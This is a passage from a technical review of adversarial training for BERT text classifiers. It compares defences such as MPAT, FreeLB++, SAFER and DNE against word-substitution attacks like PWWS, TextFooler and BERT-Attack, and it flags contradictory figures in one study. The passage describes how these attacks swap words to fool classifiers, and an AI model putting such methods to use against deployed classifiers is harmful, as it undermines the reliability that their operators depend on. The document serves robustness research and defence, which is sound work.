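$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_n\|\le\epsilon}\Big[L(\theta,\,x'_n+\delta_n,\,y_n)+\lambda\,G(x_n,x'_n)\Big]$$

$$G(x_n,x'_n)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a_n-a'_n\|_2^2$$

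Here $a_n$ and $a'_n$ are the outputs of the network's last layer before the softmax, for the original and the altered text. If they were $(1, 2)$ and $(1.3, 1.6)$, the penalty would be $\frac{1}{2}(0.09+0.16)=0.125$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, to 1. The penalty doesn't depend on $\delta_n$, so it doesn't affect the search for the worst perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues intend the penalty to keep altered texts on the semantic manifold of the original. But the penalty only pushes the model to represent the two texts alike, so it cannot correct a bad paraphrase. If a synonym has changed the meaning of a review, the penalty trains the model to ignore the difference. The perplexity filter doesn't prevent this, since in the published algorithm it runs before the synonym swaps.

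The size of the benign perturbation is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe a ball of radius 0.0005, but their algorithm separately limits each number in $\delta$ to between $-0.0005$ and $0.0005$. BERT uses 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word, so for a review of 300 such pieces, the whole perturbation could have a length of up to 0.24, nearly 500 times the stated radius.

Even with these additions, training covers so few of the possible rewordings that it will almost never have included an attacker's exact text. If MPAT still protects against that text, either the text is close to versions included in training, or training also helps with texts far from its examples. The second possibility would weaken Zhang and colleagues' argument, because benign training might then help with texts far from its examples too.

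### The results on BERT

Zhang and colleagues used three datasets: IMDB film reviews, short AG News items in four topics, and SNLI sentence pairs. For SNLI, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. They tested BERT and four older types of network, but compared the defences in full only on BERT. One of the defences was SAFER, an earlier method that classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the answers.

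The attack success rates on BERT, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | Benign training | SAFER | MPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS | 44.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 56.3 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 87.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| AG News | PWWS | 33.9 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 12.9 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 37.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 75.2 | 39.5 | 67.9 | 20.3 |
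| SNLI | PWWS | 29.3 | 31.1 | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 44.6 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 74.0 | 74.5 | 29.6 | 25.4 |

Attacks had the lowest success rate against MPAT in every row. With MPAT, BERT's accuracy on unaltered test texts also rose slightly on all three datasets, for example from 91.7% to 92.3% on IMDB.

The results for benign training are more mixed than one would expect from the argument. On SNLI, it slightly raised the success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack, and on IMDB it did little against BERT-Attack. But it cut TextFooler's success rate from 56.3% to 9.6% on IMDB and from 37.7% to 6.2% on AG News, and MPAT lowered these figures by only another 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

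TextFooler's texts are clearly malicious. Either they lie outside the ball, and benign training does protect there, or they lie inside it, and the premise about attackers' texts is false for this attack. Only measurements of distance could show which is true. The four premises also don't explain why benign training works so much better against TextFooler than against PWWS, which swaps words in much the same way.

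To find out which parts of MPAT matter, Zhang and colleagues trained further models with only some of them. The figures match those for PWWS elsewhere in the paper, so that was presumably the attack. The success rates on BERT were:

| Training | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign perturbations only | 51.8 | 24.8 | 31.1 |
| Paraphrases only | 40.3 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| Synonym swaps only | 18.6 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
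| Synonym swaps and benign perturbations | 18.2 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Full MPAT | 17.0 | 12.9 | 10.2 |

Synonym swaps account for most of MPAT's reduction in attack success. On IMDB, they alone lower the success rate to 18.6%, and the rest of MPAT lowers it by only 1.6 points more. On AG News, adding paraphrases raises the success rate from 10.2% to 12.9%, although accuracy under attack also rises, from 83.6% to 89.2%. Benign perturbations make a clear difference on SNLI when combined with synonym swaps. These results don't show what the penalty contributes, because no variant removes only the penalty.

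The results for the older networks fit the argument better than those for BERT. On IMDB, PWWS succeeded 76.1% of the time against an undefended LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and 76.6% of the time after benign training. Synonym swaps alone cut the success rate to 12.4%. Against a network that looks at short runs of words, PWWS succeeded 59.5% of the time with no defense and 75.1% after benign training, while synonym swaps cut the rate to 12.6%.

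### What the comparison can establish

These results show fairly clearly that training on synonyms protects against attacks that use synonyms. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why synonym swaps helped more than paraphrases. The overlap is closest for PWWS, which also uses WordNet. But overlap can't explain all of the protection, since BERT-Attack gets its words from BERT's predictions, and MPAT reduced that attack's success rate on IMDB by far more than benign training did.

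The comparison is also unfair to adversarial training on embeddings, because it includes no version with a large radius. When Zhang and colleagues tuned MPAT, they tried radii only from 0.0001 to just under 0.001. They cite the benchmark by Li and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training is weak, but in that benchmark a version with a much larger search area does far better. So the test does not separate the effect of using real words from the effect of searching farther away. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two by leaving the training texts unaltered and increasing the radius until the search area reached the synonyms.

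The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' test seem to have been weaker than in other studies. TextFooler succeeded 56.3% of the time against their undefended BERT on IMDB, but 88.8% of the time in Li and colleagues' benchmark. In Nguyen and Luu's (2022) *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, PWWS reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 6.5% and TextFooler reduced it to 2.3%, compared with 59.4% and 43.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Yet both of the other studies let attacks change no more than 10% of the words in a review. Zhang and colleagues don't say what limits they used.

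Weak attacks make every defence look better, including benign training. When Li and colleagues tested FreeLB, a form of benign training with a small radius, TextFooler still succeeded 68.3% of the time on IMDB. This is far above 9.6%, so the most striking result in favour of benign training may be due more to a weak attack than to the training.

Zhang and colleagues also chose MPAT's replacement rate and radius by trying 25 combinations and taking the one with the lowest attack success rate. They do not mention using separate texts for this, which may have given MPAT a further advantage. They also drew ten samples of 1,000 texts from each dataset and attacked BERT with PWWS, and found that MPAT's lead was far too large to be due to the choice of test texts. But they don't describe training each model more than once, so this check does not rule out luck in training.

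### Figures that conflict

Several of the published numbers cannot be right as they stand, because they contradict each other. The success rate of PWWS against benign-trained BERT on IMDB is 31.8% in the main comparison and 51.8% in the experiment on MPAT's parts. The rate against the undefended model is 44.6%, so the first figure implies that benign training reduced the attack's success and the second that it increased it. Yet the accuracies under attack reported with the two figures are almost the same, at 69.3% and 70.4%. The attack's success rate against MPAT in the same setting also differs, at 11.7% in one place and 17.0% in the other.

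The figures for the undefended model are also inconsistent. Its accuracy on IMDB was 91.9% before the PWWS attack and 59.4% after it. The attack's success rate should therefore be 35.4% of the texts it tried to alter (32.5 / 91.9), but the published rate is 44.6%.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate cannot add up to more than 100%. If a model still gets 60% of all texts right after an attack, at most 40% can have gone wrong, and the attack's success rate cannot be higher than that. In the main comparison on BERT, the two figures add up to more than 100% in 19 of 36 cases. The largest sum for benign training is for BERT-Attack on IMDB, with an accuracy of 34.7% and a success rate of 77.4%. Both figures could be true only if the model's accuracy before the attack was more than 150%.

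Some models did better under attack than without one. One of the older networks, trained with MPAT, correctly classified 88.2% of the IMDB texts before BERT-Attack and 93.7% after it. An attack that leaves misclassified texts alone cannot raise accuracy. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues calculated some of the figures on different sets of texts, or defined success differently for different attacks.

MPAT still ranks above benign training. It did better in all nine comparisons on BERT, on both success rate and accuracy under attack, and many of the gaps are large. But it is uncertain how large the advantage really is, and whether benign training gave BERT any protection against PWWS on IMDB.

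### Where attackers' texts lie

Zhang and colleagues looked at some of the texts that still fooled their model. In one headline, PWWS had changed "US election" to "uracil election" (uracil is a component of RNA). They report that these texts often contain hate speech or provocative language, which is rare in the news items used for training. They say such texts fool the model because they are "far from the boundary of the manifold of the task".

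This is hard to reconcile with the premise that attackers' texts have the same meaning as the originals. If they did, they would lie on the original's semantic manifold, and the problem would be that the decision region is too small to contain it. Both claims might hold for an odd rewording that keeps its meaning but doesn't look like ordinary news, since the task's manifold presumably consists of texts that do. But "uracil election" doesn't mean what "US election" means, and it doesn't look like ordinary news either.

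Nguyen and Luu provide better evidence that attackers' texts are unusual. They found that language models' representations of whole adversarial texts tend to lie away from the surface formed by those of natural texts. They therefore trained a generative network to produce representations like those of natural texts. For each new text, their defence generates several candidates, picks the one closest to the text's own representation, and passes that to the classifier instead. On IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.3% to 44.2% and left its accuracy on unaltered reviews practically unchanged. On AG News, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 39.2% to 70.0%.

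This supports part of the argument against benign training, because texts far from all natural texts are also likely to be outside small balls around the training texts. However, it gives a different reason for the failure. Zhang and colleagues blame decision regions that are too small to include ordinary rewordings, and MPAT tries to expand those regions by training on more rewordings. If many successful attacks use texts that no ordinary writer would produce, training on better paraphrases would not bring the model any closer to them. MPAT's random synonyms might work partly because they are often as odd as the attacker's.

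## Whether embedding perturbations fail because they are too small

If benign training fails because its perturbations are too small, larger ones should work better. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, but Li and colleagues had in their 2021 benchmark. Adversarial training was weak when perturbations were kept within a small radius. Without that limit, it beat almost every other defence they tested, and they concluded that adversarial training methods "are still the most effective defenders".

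### The radius experiment

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT classifiers on AG News and IMDB reviews. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, the last of which can misspell words as well as replace them. Every attack had the same limits on similarity, changed words and queries, and any defence that needed a list of synonyms got a different list from the attackers'.

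They then trained classifiers with PGD and with FreeLB at several radii. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on AG News for unaltered texts and under two of the attacks.

| Training | Radius | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
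| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

For PGD, the small radius was clearly the problem. Training with a radius of 0.01 barely improved the model's accuracy against TextFooler, but a radius of 0.1 doubled it. Raising the radius to 1 added only 1.6 points more. Accuracy on unaltered texts did not fall, so the usual worry that a large radius ruins the model does not seem to apply at these sizes.

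Increasing the radius helped FreeLB less consistently. It helped a good deal against TextFooler but not against BERT-Attack, where the smallest radius did best by a point. At radius 0.01, FreeLB had also gained most of its protection against BERT-Attack, while PGD had gained little.

### Why the number of steps sets the reach

In this experiment, removing the limit gave exactly the same results as a radius of 1. The search never reached a distance of 1, because the number and length of its steps also limit how far it can go. If each step has a length of 0.03 and the search starts at the original embeddings, five steps can move the embeddings at most 0.15, and thirty steps at most 0.9. With a radius of 0.01, the first step overshoots, the projection pulls the perturbation back, and the remaining steps can only move it around inside the ball. Extra steps are useful only if the radius is large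 enough to let the search go farther.

Li and colleagues therefore dropped the projection from FreeLB and controlled the reach through the number of steps, using 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. They called the result FreeLB++. Its accuracy under attack, in percent, compares with other training methods as follows:

| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
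|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| On altered texts | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

The second row fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' argument. Training on altered texts uses real words, and the defender has to know the attack algorithm to produce those texts. FreeLB++ uses perturbed embeddings that match no word, yet it did better against TextFooler by 13 points on AG News and 26 on IMDB.

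The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ scored about two points below ordinary FreeLB. With 1,000 test texts, that gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The best defence against this attack on AG News was RanMASK, at 49.5%. It hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the model's answers, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered texts to 91.7%. On IMDB, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under BERT-Attack by 18 points over FreeLB, so its failure to help on AG News can't be due only to BERT's suggested words lying too far from the originals.

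Later tests of FreeLB++ gave mixed results. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind FreeLB, ran it with 10, 30 and 50 steps. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 34.6% with FreeLB to 39.5%, 49.8% and 50.2% with FreeLB++. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, FreeLB scored 42.7%, and FreeLB++ scored 41.9%, 45.6% and 45.5%. Against BAE, which like BERT-Attack takes its words from BERT, FreeLB++ did worse than FreeLB on SST-2 (42.9% against 46.7%, with 30 steps) but better on IMDB.

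*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found an even smaller benefit on another set of short film reviews. FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 13.8% to 16.4% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered texts from 86.0% to 84.2%. The attacks in this study could change the meaning more, since the minimum similarity was 0.5, compared with 0.84 in Li and colleagues' study, although the two teams may have computed similarity somewhat differently. Enlarging the search clearly helped on IMDB in two separate studies. On short texts, the benefit seems to depend on the dataset and on how freely the attack may change the words.

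### Whether the larger ball contains the attacker's words

A larger ball can include the embeddings of the replacement words, but recent measurements suggest that this explains at most part of these gains.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each of the 30,522 words and word pieces in the vocabulary of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, lies from its nearest neighbour. It measured distance as the largest difference in any single number of the embedding. The closest pair were 0.030 apart, and the median distance was 0.106. Straight-line distance is never smaller than this measure, so in BERT-tiny a ball of radius 0.01 around a text's embeddings contains no other text. Even if MPAT's limit of 0.0005 applies to each number separately, it is a sixtieth of the distance between the closest pair.

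This supports the claim that attackers' texts lie outside the small balls that benign training often uses. But a radius of 0.1 is also too small to reach the nearest neighbour for more than half of BERT-tiny's vocabulary, and an attacker usually changes several words, which moves the text farther still. At that radius, PGD training doubled accuracy under TextFooler. If the larger BERT model in the benchmark has embeddings on a similar scale, the training must have protected it against many texts outside the ball. That would contradict the strict reading of the fourth premise, that training extends a decision region only near its examples. However, this inference combines results from two models, and Li and colleagues did not measure distances in their own.

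Training inside the ball could have this effect because a perturbation within the ball can change every position in the text at once, whereas a word swap changes one. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares its perturbations with the distances between words and their typos, synonyms and antonyms, but warns that distance alone is a poor guide to how difficult an attack is.

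To see how much this matters, take a news item of 44 words, the average length in AG News, and suppose that the model's score is equally sensitive to each word. A perturbation of total length $\epsilon$, spread evenly, moves each word by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{44}$, or about $0.15\,\epsilon$. But the 44 small effects add up, and in the worst direction they lower the score by

$$44\times\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{44}}\,g=\sqrt{44}\,\epsilon\, g\approx 6.6\,\epsilon\, g,$$

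where $g$ is the fall in the score per unit of movement of one word. Moving a single word would have to cover $6.6\,\epsilon$ to do the same damage. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains changes as harmful as the worst possible move of one word by 0.66. A model that withstands them has probably become less sensitive to each word, and that helps against real swaps too. The calculation treats the network as linear, which is reasonable only for small movements.

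### Why reaching too far can hurt

In Li and colleagues' experiments, more steps helped only up to a point. Accuracy on unaltered texts peaked at 5 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and about 10 for PGD without the projection, then declined. They argue that a short search explores too little of the embedding space to prepare the model for a strong attack, while a long one produces examples that no longer resemble the original, and training on too many of these harms the model.

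FreeLB++ may tolerate more steps than PGD because it averages over steps, as Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB does, so even a long search includes some examples close to the original text. PGD trains the model only on the final perturbation.

To see where a long search can end up, Formento and colleagues perturbed a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods for about 30 steps and then replaced each shifted embedding with the nearest real word. The phrase "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". A model trained on this input must still label it as sports news, which is harmless here because Woods's name and the subject survive. In a film review, a similar search could easily remove the words that determine the correct label. The example is extreme, however. Formento and colleagues report a step size of 5, so the search could have gone far beyond the distances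 in Li and colleagues' radius experiment.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the decision boundary. They took training sentences from SST-2 and had a program swap words until a BERT classifier got each sentence wrong. Then they trained a new classifier on the altered sentences alone, with the original labels. It learned them almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of unaltered test sentences correctly. They then undid only the last swap in each sentence, which put the sentence back on the correct side of the boundary, and trained again. Accuracy on unaltered sentences rose to about 93%, the same as after ordinary training.

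They call the second kind of text "friendly" and conclude that training texts are harmful when they cross the boundary. They suggest that a search with too many steps causes the same problem by moving texts too far across it.

SST-2 has only two classes, so guessing would get about half the sentences right. A classifier that gets only 15% right has learned something close to the opposite of the correct rule. The program had altered every training sentence until the cues that the first classifier relied on pointed to the wrong class, so a new classifier trained only on these sentences could learn those cues with their labels reversed.

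Adversarial training normally includes the original texts as well, and the harm is then much smaller. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues added the boundary-crossing sentences to the original training set, accuracy on unaltered sentences was 92.2%, compared with 92.7% with friendly sentences and 92.4% with ordinary training. When they also used FreeLB++ with 30 steps, the gap between boundary-crossing and friendly sentences grew, with accuracies of 90.9% and 92.7%. Friendly sentences also gave slightly better protection. Under the TextBugger attack, accuracy was 53.8% with friendly sentences and 51.5% with boundary-crossing ones.

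Training on examples that cross the boundary does some harm, but the crossing alone can't be the cause. Every successful attack produces a text on the wrong side, and adversarial training is meant to move the boundary so that such texts end up on the right side. The harm probably depends on how far past the boundary an example lies and whether its label is still correct.

Friendly texts also make good starting points for a gradient search. Zhu, Gu and colleagues added a single gradient step to both the original and the friendly texts during training. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler was 58.3%, compared with 50.2% for FreeLB++ with 50 steps, and on SST-2 the two were about the same. A short search from a friendly text did at least as well as a long search from the original, which favours MPAT's remedy over simply increasing the radius. But a word-swap program produced the friendly texts,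 so the model had already seen the same general kind of swap that the test attacks used.

### What the covering result implies for text

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's proof that balls around training points cover almost none of the tube around the data is a comparison of volumes. The $n$ balls together can cover at most $n$ times the volume of one ball. The tube contains, at every point of the surface, a smaller ball that extends in the $d-k$ spare dimensions. Dividing one volume by the other gives the number of training points needed to cover the tube:

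$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2+1\right)}{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}\cdot\frac{V}{\epsilon^{k}}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the surface, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a two-dimensional surface, the bound simplifies to $n\ge dV/(2\pi\epsilon^2)$. If the surface is a flat square with sides of 20 and the balls have radius 1, covering the tube takes at least 764 training points in a space of 12 dimensions and almost 32,000 in 502 dimensions. Covering the square itself takes only 225 points, however many dimensions the space has.

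For text, it matters whether the balls must cover the whole tube or only the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's attacker starts on the surface and moves off it in any direction. Zhang and colleagues' attacker writes texts that mean the same as the original, so those texts stay on the surface, which here is the semantic manifold. Against that attacker, the balls need to cover only the surface, and the number of spare dimensions no longer matters.

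Covering the surface may still be hopeless. The kind of grid that covers a two-dimensional square with a couple of hundred points needs about $10^{15}$ points to cover a ten-dimensional surface with the same sides and radius. There is no agreed figure for how many dimensions a text can vary in without changing its meaning, but ten doesn't seem high for a 200-word film review. A larger radius does help here, since doubling it cuts the number of points by a factor of $2^k$ for $k$ dimensions, which is 1,024 for ten.

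If the radius is too large, balls around texts with different labels overlap, and training would require two answers for the same input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore set the radius at $R$, half the distance between the closest points of different classes. They prove that if training guarantees correct answers within $R$ of every training point, and every point on the surface lies within $R-\epsilon$ of a training point, then the model is robust to an attacker who moves up to $\epsilon$ off the surface. Training in balls can therefore work in their theory, but it requires a large radius and dense data.

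Several of the assumptions fit text poorly. The theorem about the tube requires a smooth surface, but texts are separate points. The theorem also lets the attacker move in any direction, whereas someone who swaps words can reach only a finite set of points. Most of the uncovered tube contains no texts, so leaving it uncovered does no harm unless the attacker can change embeddings directly. The large number of spare dimensions and the shortage of data do carry over to text. The assumption that a model behaves arbitrarily outside the balls is doubtful for any real network, and the results at radius 0.1 make it more doubtful for BERT.

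Khoury and Hadfield-Menell propose a training method that needs no radius, as an alternative to balls. They tested it on synthetic data and images, where the distance between two inputs is easier to interpret than it is for texts.

### How recent work chooses the radius

Researchers still have no standard way to choose a radius for text. Later accounts disagree even on the radius used in the original FreeLB. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of the usual very small value, 0.01. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) gives a range of 0.15 to 0.6, with three steps of 0.025 to 0.15, and attributes these settings to the original paper. If that is right, three steps could move the perturbation up to 0.45 from its starting point. Benign training in practice would then use larger perturbations than the second premise suggests, and part of FreeLB++'s advantage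 would come from its additional steps rather than from removing the limit on perturbation size.

Some researchers choose the radius with no attacker in mind. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) trains BERT on small sets of customers' banking questions to make it cope with noisy input. It limits the change to each number in the embedding to 0.0001, because this was large enough to raise the loss consistently and small enough to keep sentences close to their original meaning. That limit is 300 times smaller than the distance between the closest pair of embeddings in BERT-tiny. It may well be sensible for noise, but it is of little help in choosing a radius to defend against word swaps.

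*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) perturbs the internal representations of chat models. It reports that attacks succeed less often as the radius grows, with little further benefit beyond 1, similar to Li and colleagues' PGD results.

These numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things. A limit of 0.1 on the whole text leaves less room for each word as the text gets longer, while a limit on each word does not. A limit on each number in an embedding allows a longer perturbation in models whose embeddings contain more numbers. In its experiments on GPT-2, an older text-generating model, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) limits the perturbation of each word separately, to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average length of the embeddings. This makes the setting easier to carry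 from one model to another, but the average length of an embedding does not determine how far a word is from its synonyms.

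## Whether training on synonyms covers an attacker's word choices

Training on real words removes the need to choose a radius, but no program can train on more than a tiny fraction of the possible rewordings. If 20 words in a text each have five options, the original and four synonyms, the text has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion. MPAT trains on one version of each text per pass through the data, so ten passes include at most ten versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that IMDB film reviews had a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions under its word list, and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

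### What has to generalise

Training on a handful of versions can still work if the model learns something about single swaps that also holds for combinations. Twenty words with four synonyms each allow only 80 single swaps, and the same swap appears in many training texts. If the swaps' effects on the model's score simply add up, a model that is barely sensitive to any of the 80 is safe against all 95 trillion versions.

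The effects have to be very small, though. Suppose a review scores 2.5 for "positive", the model calls it negative if the score falls below zero, and the five options at each position change the score by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In a random version, most of these changes cancel out. Only about one in 36,000 lowers the score to zero or below, so training on random versions would almost never include a mistake to correct. An attacker who always picks the worst option needs just 13 swaps. For the review to be safe against every combination, the worst swaps must lower the score by less than 0.125 on average.

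Swapping synonyms would have no effect on a model that used the same embedding for a word and all its synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered this, but synonyms have synonyms of their own, so 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have shared one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Running a cheaper attack during training

The obvious improvement on random synonyms is to search for harmful ones, but this takes time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, blame slow attacks for the limited success of earlier synonym training, because a slow attack can't supply enough examples aimed at the model as it currently stands. Their own attack doesn't submit every candidate word to the model. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss for each word's embedding once, and estimates the effect of replacing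 word $w$ with synonym $s$ as

$$\big(v(s)-v(w)\big)\cdot g$$

where $v$ gives a word's embedding. This makes the attack about 20 times faster than earlier ones. The estimate is accurate only if the network is close to linear over the distance between the two words.

A2T, the fast attack from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, uses the gradient only to decide which words to replace first. It also checks similarity of meaning with a smaller network than TextFooler does. The paper tested A2T-trained models against four attacks not used in training: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PSO, which takes its words from HowNet, another lexical database. The table gives attack success rates on BERT, in percent, for IMDB reviews and for MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

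| Attack | IMDB, ordinary training | IMDB, A2T training | MR, ordinary training | MR, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

On IMDB, the protection clearly extends to words from other sources, but on MR the training gives hardly any protection against TextFooler, BAE or PWWS. MR's small training set of 8,500 sentences can't be the whole explanation, because SNLI has 550,000 training examples and TextFooler's success rate there fell only from 97.5% to 92.2%.

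The paper also tested the A2T-trained model on 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary model. The trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler ran again, this time against the trained model, it found new versions that fooled the model in 66% of its attempts.

A2T-MLM, a variant of A2T, takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions instead of from synonym embeddings. On SNLI, training against A2T cut A2T's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6% but only lowered A2T-MLM's from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training against A2T-MLM cut A2T-MLM's success rate to 37.1% but only lowered A2T's to 47.2%. The two attacks search in the same way, so most of the protection on SNLI was specific to the source of the words. On IMDB, more of the protection carried over from one attack to the other.

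### Regions and random rewording

ASCC (Dong and colleagues) and DNE (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*) train on mixtures of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms. DNE also mixes in the synonyms of those synonyms, with less weight on the more distant words.

DNE uses the extension because it also relies on random mixtures after training, when it classifies several mixed versions of each incoming text and combines the answers. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", DNE mixes "movie" with its synonyms, which may differ from those of "film". Training on the larger region makes the model more likely to have learned the right answer for these mixtures.

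Another advantage of mixtures is that each training step moves the several embeddings in a mixture together. Training on a single swapped word moves only that word's embedding, which can move it away from those of its synonyms and undo some of the protection.

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) works only with real words. It prepares a set of up to 100 related words for each word. To classify a text, it makes many copies, replaces each word in each copy with a random member of that word's set, and returns the class the model predicts most often across the copies. The model trains on texts altered in the same way.

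This helps because the sets for "film" and "movie" are largely the same, so the random copies look much alike whichever word the attacker chose. Ye and colleagues turn the overlap into a certificate, a proof that no permitted combination of swaps can change the answer. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its set that word $i$ has in common with any of its synonyms. Even if the attacker replaces all $L$ words, no class can gain or lose more than $1-\prod q_i$ of the vote. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

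$$p_1-p_2 \;>\; 2\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{L} q_i\Big)$$

where $p_1$ is the winning class's share of the vote and $p_2$ is the runner-up's. With 20 replaceable words and an overlap of 99% for each, the right-hand side is 0.36, and a vote of 90% to 10% is enough. With an overlap of 95%, it is 1.28, and even a unanimous vote fails.

The overlap therefore has to be almost complete. SAFER achieves this by following chains of synonyms. If a chain has at most 100 words, every word in it gets the same set, so the overlap is 100%. Larger sets make certificates easier to obtain but distort the text more. For one small network on IMDB, raising the limit from 100 words to 1,000 cut accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.1% to 67.5%. With BERT and a limit of 100, SAFER certified correct answers for 87.35% of IMDB reviews, whereas TextFooler had cut an undefended BERT's accuracy to 20.1%.

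### When the attacker uses another list

In the original tests of ASCC, DNE and SAFER, the defense used the attacker's own list of synonyms. Li and colleagues ran the three methods on AG News with that list, which came from counter-fitted embeddings, and with a different one from ordinary GloVe embeddings. About 70% of the words in the GloVe list also appeared in the attacker's list, and for those words, 73% of the GloVe synonyms were also on the attacker's list.

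Accuracy under attack, in percent, was:

| Defence | TextFooler, same list | TextFooler, different list | TextBugger, same list | TextBugger, different list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

An undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger. With a different list, each method therefore lost more than half of its gain against TextFooler.

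This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a model is weakest against texts unlike those used in training. But it also counts against their remedy, because synonym training, including MPAT, leaves out words that aren't on the synonym list, just as benign training leaves out words whose embeddings lie too far away.

FreeLB++ did better against TextFooler without any synonym list (51.5%) than SAFER, DNE or ASCC did with the attacker's own list, so having that list helps less than one might expect.

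The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of a mismatch, because the defender's list was worse as well as different. Ordinary GloVe embeddings often place antonyms close together, so the defences were partly training on words that change the meaning. A different list of equal quality might have weakened the defences less. Even with the mismatched list, they still gave some protection. On IMDB, SAFER raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 39.5%, while DNE raised it to 28.0% and ASCC to 19.4%.

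Li and colleagues averaged the model's scores over SAFER's random copies, but SAFER's certificate applies to a majority vote. With voting, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 78.6% instead of 31.8%, even with the mismatched list. They attribute this to the attack rather than to better coverage. Votes are often nearly unanimous, so a swap that brings the model closer to a mistake may not change the count, which leaves the attack program with no sign of progress to follow.

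### Training without a list

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, return to perturbing embeddings because this doesn't require guessing the attacker's words. Their method, FAT, is a faster version of PGD training. They compared perturbations found in one gradient step with those found in several, and found that over 90% of the components had the same sign. FAT therefore takes only one step. It starts in the direction it found for the same text in the previous pass through the data, which agrees with the new direction in 77% to 97% of components.

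PGD training with five steps needs six backward passes for each text and FAT needs two, so FAT can go through the data thirty times in the time PGD takes to do so ten times. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. On the QNLI dataset, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
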